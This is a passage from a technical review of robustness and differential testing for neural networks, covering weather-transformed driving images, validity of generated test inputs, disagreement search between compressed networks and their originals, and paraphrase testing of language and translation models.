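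Rambo made 4,112 of the 4,448 errors in fog. Those 4,112 are almost two thirds of all 6,339 errors, so the total is mostly evidence of one weakness in one network. Chauffeur, by contrast, made more than three times as many errors in rain as in fog.

The total also depends on λ:

| λ | Simple changes (ε = 0.03) | Fog | Rain | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
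| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 7 | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

With λ = 1, the limit equals the network's average squared error, so some unaltered images would normally break the rule too. Errors from simple changes almost disappear as λ rises because most were small. The number of fog errors falls by only 69% between λ = 1 and λ = 10, so many were large. Comparing the totals across values of λ is more useful than any single total because it separates slight changes in steering from serious ones.

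The images that broke the rule had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals. The 0.41 had to be high, since an image breaks the rule only if its error is large. The low error on the originals shows that the networks usually steered well on them, so the changes to the images probably caused most of the errors.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and found that 130 of them (2%) were false positives, meaning the steering was safe. The rate ranged from under 1% for fog to 8% for the simple changes. They describe their check as subjective. They judged whether the steering was safe, not whether the image was realistic, so an error on an unrealistic image could still count as genuine.

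DeepTest then retrained Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy images. On the rest, Epoch's mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Those images had the same Photoshop effects as the training images, so the improvement is not evidence that Epoch would steer better in real rain.

### DeepRoad's generated weather

Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and that its rain is lines drawn over a dry scene. In real rain, the camera usually gets wet and the picture blurs. Snow is harder than rain or fog to imitate with a filter, because it changes the road and the roadside trees differently. Tian and colleagues accept that their rain and fog may not match any real conditions, where the picture depends on things like the position of the sun and the size of the drops.

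DeepRoad generates its weather with UNIT, a method that learns to translate images from one collection into the style of another without needing sunny and snowy photographs of the same place. An encoder network turns a sunny image into a list of numbers that should describe the scene but not its weather, and a generator network turns those numbers into a snowy image. A third network is trained to distinguish generated images from real snowy ones, and training adjusts the generator until the third network classifies its images as real. Translating the image to snow and back must also roughly restore the original, which makes the generator less likely to move the road.

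The researchers trained UNIT on 1,000 frames from one YouTube video for snow and 1,000 frames from another for heavy rain, so its images imitate only the conditions in those two videos. They also removed frames that showed windscreen wipers, although wipers are normal in rain.

Unlike DeepTest's relaxed rule, DeepRoad's fixed bound on the change in steering angle compares two outputs of the same network and needs no human angle. The three networks again came from Udacity's competition:

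| Weather | Network | Changes over 10° | Changes over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 0 |

The results for Autumn are suspicious because all 5,279 of its inconsistencies in rain exceed 40 degrees, while the steering angles in Udacity's data range only from 25 degrees left to 25 degrees right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because, unlike Chauffeur, it has no memory of earlier predictions or frames.

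The way the test images were made may also have caused errors. Autumn's input is the calculated motion between frames, and UNIT translates each frame separately, so raindrops and textures could jump from one frame to the next and look like movement. Rambo, which made most of DeepTest's fog errors, also works from differences between frames, but it made only 27 errors in rain. Neither team tested this explanation, but it is a good reason to keep added weather consistent across a video.

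As evidence of realism, Zhang and colleagues show generated images beside YouTube frames and judge them visually similar. They did not ask anyone else.

### How people judge generated test images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 paid assessors to label images from five test generators. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Validity is weaker than realism, since an edited photograph of a dog may look strange and still be recognisable as a dog.

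DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter the pixels of a seed image. The researchers adapted DeepXplore to test a single network. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make images with a generative network, while DeepJanus redraws digits as adjustable curves. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of images that people found valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept the seed's label.

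| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

People could read 90% of Sinvad's house-number images, but only 9% of the readable ones still showed the original digit, so readability and label preservation need to be checked separately. A tester who assumed the labels were unchanged would count many correct classifications of the new digits as errors. The tester could still use the same images to compare a network with a surrogate, because that comparison does not depend on the label.

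The study's seeds were all images of the digit 5 or photographs of pizza, and each generator supplied only 20 photographs. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella excluded any image the two disagreed on. This removed 24% to 32% of each generator's house-number images. The excluded images were probably the least clear, so the table may overstate how many images were easy to recognise.

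*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) has several people check whether images from newer generators are valid and still match their original labels. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adds a realism score and lets people answer "unsure". It reports the share of unsure answers as a measure of ambiguity, which keeps the doubtful images in the results.

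When a generator makes too many images to check them all, checking a sample can be enough. In *DiffGAN* (2024), which generates images for differential testing, three experts judged whether the images in a shuffled sample were valid, without knowing which tool had made each one. Repeatedly resampling their answers gave a range for the share of valid images in the whole set.

People often disagree about how realistic driving scenes look. *AutoMT* (2025), which uses language models to create metamorphic tests, had users rate 118 changed scenes. The average rating was 3.61, and 64.5% of the scenes scored above neutral. Some users complained that scenes were blurry and unnaturally smooth. Agreement between raters was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a tester should not rely on one person's judgment of realism.

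### Automatic filters and their errors

A filter that recognised invalid images could replace much of this work. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, built one from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. An autoencoder rebuilds images well only when they resemble its training data, so the filter rejects any image that the autoencoder is unlikely to rebuild accurately.

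Dola and colleagues used ordinary images and images from an unrelated collection to decide how strict the filter should be. When they tested handwritten digits against images of clothing, the filter wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and wrongly accepted 1.42% of the clothing. When they tested house numbers against images of animals and vehicles, it wrongly rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and wrongly accepted 6.19% of the unrelated images. The filter then rejected an average of 42% of the images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic.

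But telling a digit from a shirt is easier than deciding whether a badly altered digit is still readable. Riccio and Tonella tried the same kind of filter on altered digits and compared its decisions with people's. For DeepXplore's digits, the two human judges agreed on 93 images, and the filter matched them on only 10. It rejected 65 digits that the judges could read and accepted all 18 that they could not.

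Riccio and Tonella trace the wrong rejections to the background, which is always black in the original data but often was not in DeepXplore's images. They do not explain the wrong acceptances. Some of DeepXplore's images were almost completely black or white, and a nearly blank picture may be easy for an autoencoder to rebuild. The 42% figure probably includes many images that a person could easily read.

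Which images the filter rejects also depends on its generative model. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, the filter rejected every digit that DLFuzz had made. With the autoencoder, it had rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's digits for three of the networks and less than 1% for the fourth. On photographs of objects, both filters that Riccio and Tonella tested accepted every image, including some that people could not recognise. Across all their data, the filters agreed with people 78% of the time.

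Dola and colleagues also added the filter's score to DeepXplore's objective so the search would favour images the filter accepts. This raised the number of accepted images across four digit networks from 36 to 191. They used the same filter to determine which images were valid, so its mistakes affect this result too.

Such filters have a more basic problem when the test is of a surrogate, because they reject images that differ from the training data. The surrogate in the fox example failed because dusk was missing from that data, so a strict filter could remove exactly the pictures that reveal the failure. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) also criticizes filters that only flag outliers, because they do not take the whole distribution into account and can pass both a common scene and a very rare one.

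*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) first excluded scene changes that would require the car to drive differently, which left 52. It then used an autoencoder's errors to sort these into three groups: close to the training data, moderately different and very different. A tester could group scenes the same way and report a surrogate's fidelity for each group, which would be better than discarding the unfamiliar scenes.

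### Realistic weather in 2025 and 2026

Testers can now change the weather in an image by giving a general image generator a written instruction. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion XL and checks a steering network much as DeepTest and DeepRoad did. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares four such generators with two libraries of simple filters. Each method added fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear-day images.

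Three AI models judged whether each picture showed the intended condition convincingly and kept the original scene. They accepted images from the best generator about 3.6 times as often as images from the best filter library. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night remained difficult. This supports the objection to filter-made weather, although the evidence comes from AI judges rather than people. Two of the judges were from OpenAI and Google, whose image generators were in the comparison.

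Ruck and colleagues at the company Advai report that the leading generators matched or exceeded real photographs for most conditions. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the judges saw each generated image beside its original and had to check that the scene was unchanged, but saw the real photographs alone. The researchers say that their method still needs checking against human opinion. They did not measure how reliably a generator produces the condition the tester specified. Without that control, a tester cannot make fog slightly thicker and see when two models begin to disagree.

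Methods based on the geometry of a scene offer more control. In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) estimate how far away each part of a picture is and which parts are ground. They then add reflections, puddles, fog and streaks of rain, in that order, at ten levels of intensity. The 77 people they surveyed rated real rain as the most realistic. About 61% of the ratings for the method's images were 4 or 5 out of 5, almost the same as for TPSeNCE, a generative method. The researchers had removed TPSeNCE's faulty images beforehand but did not select their own, so the comparison favoured TPSeNCE.

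Their fog uses a standard formula for the way light passes through air:

p′ = p × t + A × (1 − t)

Here p is the original pixel value, A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera. A common choice is t = e^(−s × d), where d is the distance to the object and s is the density of the fog. With s = 0.02 per metre, t is 0.67 for a car 20 metres away and 0.14 for one at 100 metres. If both cars have a pixel value of 40 and the fog has a brightness of 200, the near car's value becomes 93 and the far car's becomes 178. The far car almost disappears while the near one remains visible, as in real fog.

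Varying only s gives a tester a transformation family with one adjustable parameter. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a test that varies the density and direction of fog, under which the steering angle should stay the same. For a surrogate, a tester could look for the lowest fog density at which its output differs too much from the network's. These papers did not test this proposed use.

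It is still hard to show that artificial fog is realistic enough. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that driving research has no widely accepted measure of fog realism. In that study, 22 non-experts saw foggy versions of 20 images and had to choose the more realistic one. A forced choice can rank two methods, but the preferred method's fog may still look unlike real fog.

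Rain that looks realistic to a person may not be enough for testing either. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares artificial rain on closed test grounds with real rain by its steadiness, its mix of drop sizes and its effect on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The lidar comparison is the most relevant to testing models because it measures how rain changes the system's input.

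*FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog, comes with a warning to confirm any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. A tester can do this with a fairly small set of real photographs. If a surrogate agrees with its network on 95% of generated foggy images but only 80% of real ones, the generated fog lacks something that affects the output of at least one of the models.

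## Compressed networks tested against their originals

Phones and other small devices often can't run a full-sized network, so developers make a smaller copy that should give the same answers. This copy is the closest thing in engineering to a surrogate, because it has to imitate another model and developers compare its output with the original's.

Developers usually compress a network by pruning, quantization or distillation. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the original's outputs.

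### Disagreements on ordinary and altered images

In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present DFLARE, a tool that searches for images that a network and its compressed copy label differently. (Yongqiang Tian, who led this work, is not the Yuchi Tian who led DeepTest.) They first counted the existing images that each of three networks and its 8-bit copy labelled differently. One of the datasets was CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

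| Network | Dataset | Disagreements in training set | Disagreements in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | MNIST | 83 of 60,000 (0.14%) | 9 of 10,000 (0.09%) |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 23 of 60,000 (0.04%) | 5 of 10,000 (0.05%) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 75 of 50,000 (0.15%) | 62 of 10,000 (0.62%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts because the paper misprints some of its percentages. For example, it reports 23 of 60,000 as 0.38% instead of 0.038%.

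Other copies disagree with their originals much more often. In the DFLARE experiments, PlainNet-20 classified 87.33% of its test images correctly, and its distilled copy classified 75.89% correctly. Their labels differ whenever only one of them is right, so they must disagree on at least 11.44% of the test images. A developer would notice that from the accuracy alone, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement, because a copy can correct some of the original's mistakes while making the same number of new ones. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* reports 216 disagreements on wildlife-camera pictures for a quantized network whose accuracy had not changed.

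In the same study, an 8-bit copy of LeNet-1 disagreed with its original on 14 of the 10,000 unaltered MNIST test images. The count rose to 62 on rotated images, 172 on images with changed brightness and 542 on images with added fog, although the fog changed the accuracy gap between the models by less than one percentage point. The altered images came from a ready-made set, so finding these disagreements required no search.

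Across all the networks and datasets, 241 of 294 comparisons showed more disagreements on altered or unfamiliar data than on the ordinary test set. In one of the clear exceptions, a CIFAR-10 network and its 8-bit copy disagreed on 514 ordinary images but only 70 with changed brightness. A tester therefore can't assume that making images less familiar will make two models disagree more.

### Why images that fool one network seldom separate two

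A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes. Compression usually moves this boundary slightly, and the original and compressed networks disagree on inputs between the old boundary and the new one.

Suppose a tester adds a pattern to a picture of a 4 and slowly increases the pattern's strength. The original network switches its answer to 9 at a strength of 0.50, and the compressed copy switches at 0.51. The two disagree only between those strengths, and at 0.60 both give the same wrong answer. Methods for making adversarial images search for any change that makes one network fail, and this search does not favour the narrow range where the two networks disagree.

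Tian and colleagues checked this in a preliminary experiment, using two standard methods to make adversarial images for three compressed MNIST networks. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 images were disagreement inputs (*DiffGAN* cites the figure as 18). This rate of 0.19% is only two to four times the rate for ordinary test images on the two MNIST networks in the table. The researchers do not report results for each method separately. Separate results would be useful because one method looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so its images should be closer to the boundary.

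When a change preserves an input's correct label, any disagreement between the original and compressed networks means that at least one is wrong. But when one network misclassifies a changed input, the other rarely gives it a different label.

This result may not carry over to interpretable surrogates, which none of these experiments tested. A decision tree's boundary can lie far from its network's, so an image that fools the network might well leave the tree's answer unchanged.

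*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses the narrow gap to guide a search. It starts with 1,000 noisy copies of a seed image and favours those for which a network is nearly undecided between classes. It then mixes pixels from the favoured images, changes some pixels at random and repeats the process. The search is slow because every round runs the whole collection through the models. Favouring undecided images also doesn't guarantee a disagreement, because two models can both be undecided about an image and still give it the same label.

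The evidence that disagreements lie near the decision boundary is good but incomplete. In the study of quantized models, 462 of 500 CIFAR-10 images on which the models agreed were labeled with at least 80% confidence, compared with 110 of 536 inputs on which they disagreed. Most disagreements therefore fell below 80% confidence, but a search limited to inputs below that threshold could miss about one in five.

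### How DFLARE searches

DFLARE looks at the difference between the two models at every step. It needs only their outputs, because the software that runs compressed networks on phones usually hides the internal calculations, and networks with whole-number weights may not have a usable gradient. A decision tree has no useful gradient either, so the method would also suit many surrogates. The search works as follows:

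1. Take a seed image that both models label the same way, and choose one of six changes at random.
2. Apply the change to the best image so far, which at the start is the seed.
3. Run both models on the result. If their labels differ, save the image and stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate the image's fitness, a score for how promising it is. If the score is at least as high as the best so far, use this image as the starting point for the next change.
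5. Choose the next change and return to step 2. Give up after 180 seconds.

Tian and colleagues took the six changes from DiffChaser and regarded them as imitations of conditions in which networks are used. The stricter judgement in the last column of this table is not theirs.

| Change | Effect on the image | Realistic for a camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel change | Gives pixels arbitrary values from 0 to 255 | Rarely, though faulty pixels can look similar |
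| Gaussian noise | Adds a random amount to each pixel | Yes, especially in poor light |
| Multiplicative noise | Multiplies pixels by random amounts | For some sensors |
| Average blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Roughly, as poor focus |
| Gaussian blur | Does the same but gives nearer pixels more weight | Yes, as poor focus |
| Median blur | Replaces each pixel with the middle value nearby | No, this is an editing filter for removing specks |

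The researchers say random pixel changes imitate dirt on the lens. DeepXplore's rule for dirt is more plausible because it only lets pixels darken, whereas a random value can also turn a dark pixel white.

DFLARE builds each change on earlier ones, as DeepTest's search does, and its description gives no limit on how much the image may differ from the seed. DiffChaser limits this difference, which makes its task harder. DFLARE's developers acknowledge that some of its images may not match real data, and they did not ask people to check them.

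#### Scoring an image

The fitness of an image x is:

H(x) = D(x) / 0.001 + O(x)

D(x) is the difference between the two models' confidence in the label they share. O(x) is 1 if the models' outputs are unlike any pair of outputs seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. If the two confidences are 0.95 and 0.90, D(x) is 0.05 and adds 50 to the score. Novel outputs add only 1, as much as a 0.001 difference in confidence, so O(x) mainly affects the ranking of images with almost the same D(x).

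Without this small term, the search succeeded on 41% of seeds for the 8-bit copy of LeNet-1, down from 100%. Across all the pairs of models, the success rate fell to 83%, and the search needed about 55 times as many queries on average. A query means running both models on one image.

This is probably because the difference in confidence gives the search little direction, which also slowed DeepXplore on near-copies. Rewarding new outputs lets the search continue.

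#### Choosing the next change

DFLARE chooses each change with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method of random sampling that picks better options more often but never rules out the others. It ranks the six changes by how often each has raised the fitness when used. It then draws a candidate at random and accepts it with this probability:

(1 − 1/6)^(candidate's rank − last change's rank)

Rank 1 is the best. If the candidate ranks above the last change, the exponent is negative and the result is greater than 1, so DFLARE always accepts the candidate. If the last change ranked first and the candidate ranks fourth, the acceptance probability is (5/6)³, or about 0.58. After a rejection, DFLARE draws another candidate.

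The preference is mild and has little effect. With a purely random choice instead, the search still succeeded on every seed and needed only 5% more queries on average. Someone adapting DFLARE to surrogates could leave the preference out at first.

### What the search found

Tian and colleagues tested 21 pairs of originals and compressed copies. They used 500 seeds for each pair and repeated the experiment five times.

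| Measure | DFLARE | DiffChaser |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that led to a disagreement, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100% for every pair | 74.1% to 99.9% |
| Seeds that led to a disagreement, ImageNet | 100% for every pair | 12.0% to 21.1% |
| Average queries per disagreement | 25.0 | 3,642.5 |
| Average time per disagreement | 0.52 seconds | 52.23 seconds |

DFLARE altered images on which the two models had agreed and found disagreements, even when the test set contained almost none. This is strong evidence that low disagreement on a test set does not extend to altered images. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because nobody measured how often a camera would produce such images.

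The times are also less certain than the success rates. For the quantized copy of PlainNet-20, searches took 0.47 seconds on average, so at most 9.4% can have lasted 5 seconds or more. Yet in a separate experiment with all the test images as seeds, only 10.9% of searches on the same pair of networks succeeded within 5 seconds, and the paper does not explain the conflict.

#### Search effort as a measure of similarity

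The researchers suggest using the number of queries DFLARE needs to judge how closely a copy matches its original. To test this, they altered between 10% and 50% of a network's weights, raising or lowering each by a tenth. The more weights they altered, the fewer queries DFLARE needed, with a correlation between −0.97 and −0.98 for all three networks.

DFLARE was then tested on thirteen copies of a VGG-16 network, each with a different layer pruned. The copies' accuracy ranged from 86.24% to 86.37%, compared with 86.34% for the original, which was too small a difference to be useful for choosing between them. Yet DFLARE needed many more queries when the last convolutional layer was pruned than when the first was.

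Search effort can therefore reveal differences that accuracy does not. But it depends on which changes the tester allows, and it does not measure how much DFLARE had to distort an image. A compressed network whose prediction differs from the original's after slight blurring could receive the same score as one whose prediction differs only after several layers of noise.

#### Speech and separately trained networks

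DFLARE also tested two speech-recognition networks against their quantized copies and found a disagreement for every recording, after 5.9 to 8.4 queries on average. It stretched or shifted the recordings in time and altered their pitch or volume, changes that the networks' developers had also used in training. In one example, the original transcribed a word as "assumed" and the copy transcribed it as "summed". A single different word counted as a disagreement. That rule may be too strict for a rough transcript, but one wrong word could reverse a spoken command.

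*DiffGAN* addresses another limit of DFLARE, which stops after finding one disagreement per seed image. It searches the inputs of an image generator, so it needs no seeds, and it rewards images that differ from those it has already found. It was tested on eight pairs of separately trained networks with similar accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about close copies. In equal time, it found about four times as many disagreement inputs as DRFuzz, a tool that alters seed images to find faults in updated networks. People checked images for six of the pairs and judged 71% to 91% of DiffGAN's to be valid, compared with 58% to 82% of DRFuzz's.

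### Repairing a compressed network

A tester who has found thousands of disagreement inputs can use them to bring the compressed copy closer to its original. Tian and colleagues did this without changing the copy, by adding a small network, DREPAIR, that takes the copy's class probabilities and predicts the label the original would give.

For each pair of models, they trained DREPAIR on 400 seeds and 400 disagreement inputs and tested it on another 100 of each. On average, it corrected 32.73% of the disagreements but created new ones on 4.17% of the seeds, a net reduction of 28.56% according to the paper's table, though the text gives 30.16%. The best result was a 48.48% reduction, for a pruned copy of LeNet-4.

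One reason for the limit is that DREPAIR does not take the image as input. If the copy gives two images the same probabilities and the original gives them different labels, DREPAIR can match the original on only one of them.

The even mix of seeds and disagreement inputs also makes the repair look more useful than it would be on ordinary images. For the 8-bit copy of ResNet-20, DREPAIR corrected 15.04% of disagreements and created new ones on 0.52% of seeds. Before the repair, that copy disagreed with the original network on 62 of the 10,000 test images. If the same rates applied to the whole test set, DREPAIR would correct about 9 disagreements and create about 52, leaving more than 100. The LeNet-4 repair created no new disagreements on its test seeds, so this problem does not affect every pair.

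When the researchers ran DFLARE again on six of the repaired copies, it still found a disagreement for every seed, but it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries as before the repair.

In *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) used gradients to find altered images for which the original network's label stayed the same but the compressed network's label changed. One pruned network had the same accuracy as its original, 95.80%, yet the search found 1,959 such images among 50,000 altered ones. The researchers then continued training each compressed network on a mixture of ordinary training data and the images they had found, which they labelled with the original network's predictions instead of the true labels.

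Almost all the disagreements reportedly disappeared after the copies were trained on the images that had produced them, but a new search might still find others. In the study of quantized models, researchers instead retrained the original on disagreement inputs and quantized it again. The total number of disagreements did not fall, because new ones replaced those that the training had removed. A tester who repairs a copy should therefore search again with new images before concluding that it has become more faithful.

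### When the copy is for understanding

A developer who compresses a network wants it to remain useful on a smaller device. Correcting one of the original's mistakes is therefore an improvement in a compressed network, though it counts as a failure in a surrogate. In the study of quantized models, the compressed network was more accurate than its original in 86 of 292 comparisons.

Compressed networks are usually close to their originals, so finding even one disagreement may take a careful search. Disagreements between a network and a small decision tree are easy to find, so counting them is less useful than knowing which realistic changes cause them, how large those changes have to be, and whether such changes are likely where the developers plan to rely on the tree.

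Repair is also harder to justify for an interpretable surrogate than for a compressed network. If an extra network such as DREPAIR changes a decision tree's answer from "dog" to "fox", the tree's branches no longer explain the answer. For a compressed network on a phone, it doesn't matter to the user whether an extra network corrects the output. Retraining the tree avoids the problem, but the tree may need more branches to match the original network, and each added branch makes it harder to read.

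A surrogate may also have to match more than the network's labels. If fog lowers a network's confidence in "fox" from 0.95 to 0.55 while the tree's confidence stays at 0.95, DFLARE records no disagreement. That may be enough for a developer who needs only the label, but the tree would mislead someone who uses it to predict how the network will perform in thicker fog.

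## Paraphrase and other changes of wording

For text inputs, testers change the wording, much as they change the lighting or camera angle for images. People phrase the same request in many ways, and a model that handles one correctly may fail on another. Wording is harder to control than brightness because a small edit can alter the meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

### How testers change a text

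| Change | How testers produce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Replace a word with one from a dictionary or a language model | The new word fits a different sense: "a fork in the road" becomes "a plate in the road" |
| Paraphrase | Ask a language model to rewrite the whole sentence | The rewrite adds or drops a condition |
| Changed names | Swap a person or place for another from a list | The answer depends on the name, as in a question about England's population |
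| Typing errors | Swap two neighbouring letters | The result is another real word: "form" becomes "from" |
| Translation there and back | Translate into another language and back again | One of the translations loses part of the sentence |

*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) uses the fork example to show why a replacement has to suit its context. A masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it, usually suggests a word that fits, but not necessarily a synonym. When Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, hid the verb in "I really enjoyed the flight", the model's suggestions included "loved" and "regret".

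A translation can be wrong and still read fluently. He et al. describe a German notice that offered children up to 15 free entry to Zurich Zoo on their birthday. Google Translate left out the birthday, but the English sentence still read well. A tester who used translation to paraphrase an input could likewise end up with a sentence that means something different.

### CheckList: what should stay the same and what should move

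Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models on one skill at a time, such as handling names or negation. Two of its three types of test are metamorphic, so they need no labelled data. An invariance test changes the text in a way that should not change the output. A directional test changes the text in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction.

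One invariance test used unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines. The researchers swapped place names, such as "fly to Cuba" for "fly to Canada", and gave both versions to models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. A model failed when its predicted class changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The probability threshold excludes tweets on which the model was almost undecided and a tiny shift changed the class.

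One of the directional tests added a phrase such as "You are lame." to each tweet. A model failed on a tweet if its sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1. The table gives the failure rates of three commercial services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap place names | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
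| Swap people's names | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Google's service failed on 20.8% of the place-name swaps. Changing the destination from Cuba to Canada doesn't change how the writer feels about the airline, so in nearly all these failures at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The figures date from November 2019 and do not describe the current services.

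A model that gave every tweet the same score would pass all four tests. CheckList therefore also includes simple sentences with known answers. Google's service failed on 54.2% of sentences such as "The food is not poor", which should count as positive or neutral.

The method also helped people who knew their model well. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for one of the services used CheckList to find many bugs that its own extensive testing had missed.

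A faithful surrogate of one of these services would have to fail on the same tweets.

### Testing machine translation by sentence structure

A sentence can have several correct translations, so a tester can't demand that two outputs be identical. He and colleagues use a looser relation: if two English sentences differ by one word of the same grammatical type, their translations should have similar structures. Their method, structure-invariant testing, has four steps:

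1. Hide one noun or adjective in the original sentence and let BERT suggest replacements. Repeat this for the other nouns and adjectives.
2. Translate the original and all the changed sentences.
3. Run a parser on each translation to identify the grammatical relations between its words, such as subject or modifier.
4. Count the relations of each type and add up the differences from the original's translation. If the total exceeds a threshold, report the changed sentence as a possible error.

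Suppose one translation has three modifiers and one subject, and the other has one modifier and two subjects. The distance is |3 − 1| + |1 − 2| = 3, which is below the threshold of 4 that the researchers used in their main experiment.

In one of their examples, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. When "tall" replaced "smart", the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall." The test requires only that the translation keep the same structure, which it did not do here. This is not a paraphrase test, because the replacement changes the meaning on purpose.

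The researchers translated 200 sentences from CNN articles, and variants of those sentences, from English into Chinese, then inspected every reported sentence group by hand. For Google, 64 of the 92 reports (69.5%) contained a real translation error, and for Bing, 70 of 100 did. Comparing the translations as plain strings gave lower precision, 55% for Google and 58.8% for Bing. Raising the threshold to 15 increased precision on Bing to 86% but produced fewer reports.

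The 70% is hard to interpret for two reasons. A report counted as correct if either the original translation or the changed one contained an error, even if that error had not caused the difference in structure. He and colleagues also give no error rate for translations that their method did not flag. If half of those contained errors too, 70% precision would be only modestly better than picking sentences at random.

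They trace the false alarms to three causes: BERT sometimes produced a strange sentence, for example by changing "on the way" to "on the fact"; the parser made mistakes; and some sentences had two correct translations with different structures. Later testers have tried other relations and added repair. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes several of their methods, including TransRepair, which looks for inconsistent translations and tries to correct them automatically.

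### How far answers move under paraphrase

Recent measurements use whole-sentence paraphrases and models that write free-form answers. The most detailed comes from *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. It set the models to always give the same answer to the same text, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

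Each question in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, had about eight paraphrases. This table gives figures for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Correct on original wording | Average over all wordings | Correct on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 89.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84.9 | 80.0 | 52.2 |
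| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 | 22.2 |

The average hardly changes, but the last column is much lower, partly because a question with nine wordings gives a model nine chances to fail. A model that failed on each wording independently 3% of the time would get all nine right on only 76% of questions. These scores are comparable only when the number of paraphrases is the same.

Average accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, Faghih and colleagues compared the result for each question's original wording with the most common result across all its wordings. For Qwen-3 0.6B, about 14% of questions went from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by less than 5 points even though the result changed for 23% of the questions. Results changed less for larger models and for models that wrote out their reasoning first.

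The paper's headline figure, that up to 47% of paraphrase sets contain conflicting results, also needs caution. Its main table gives 15% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, but if that model got 94% of questions right in their original wording and only 70% right in every wording, at least 24% of the sets must contain both a right and a wrong answer.

Other studies also find that paraphrasing lowers scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters lost between 6 and 10 percentage points on paraphrased science questions. *RoParQ* (2025) finds that larger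 models are usually more consistent, though gaps in consistency remain.

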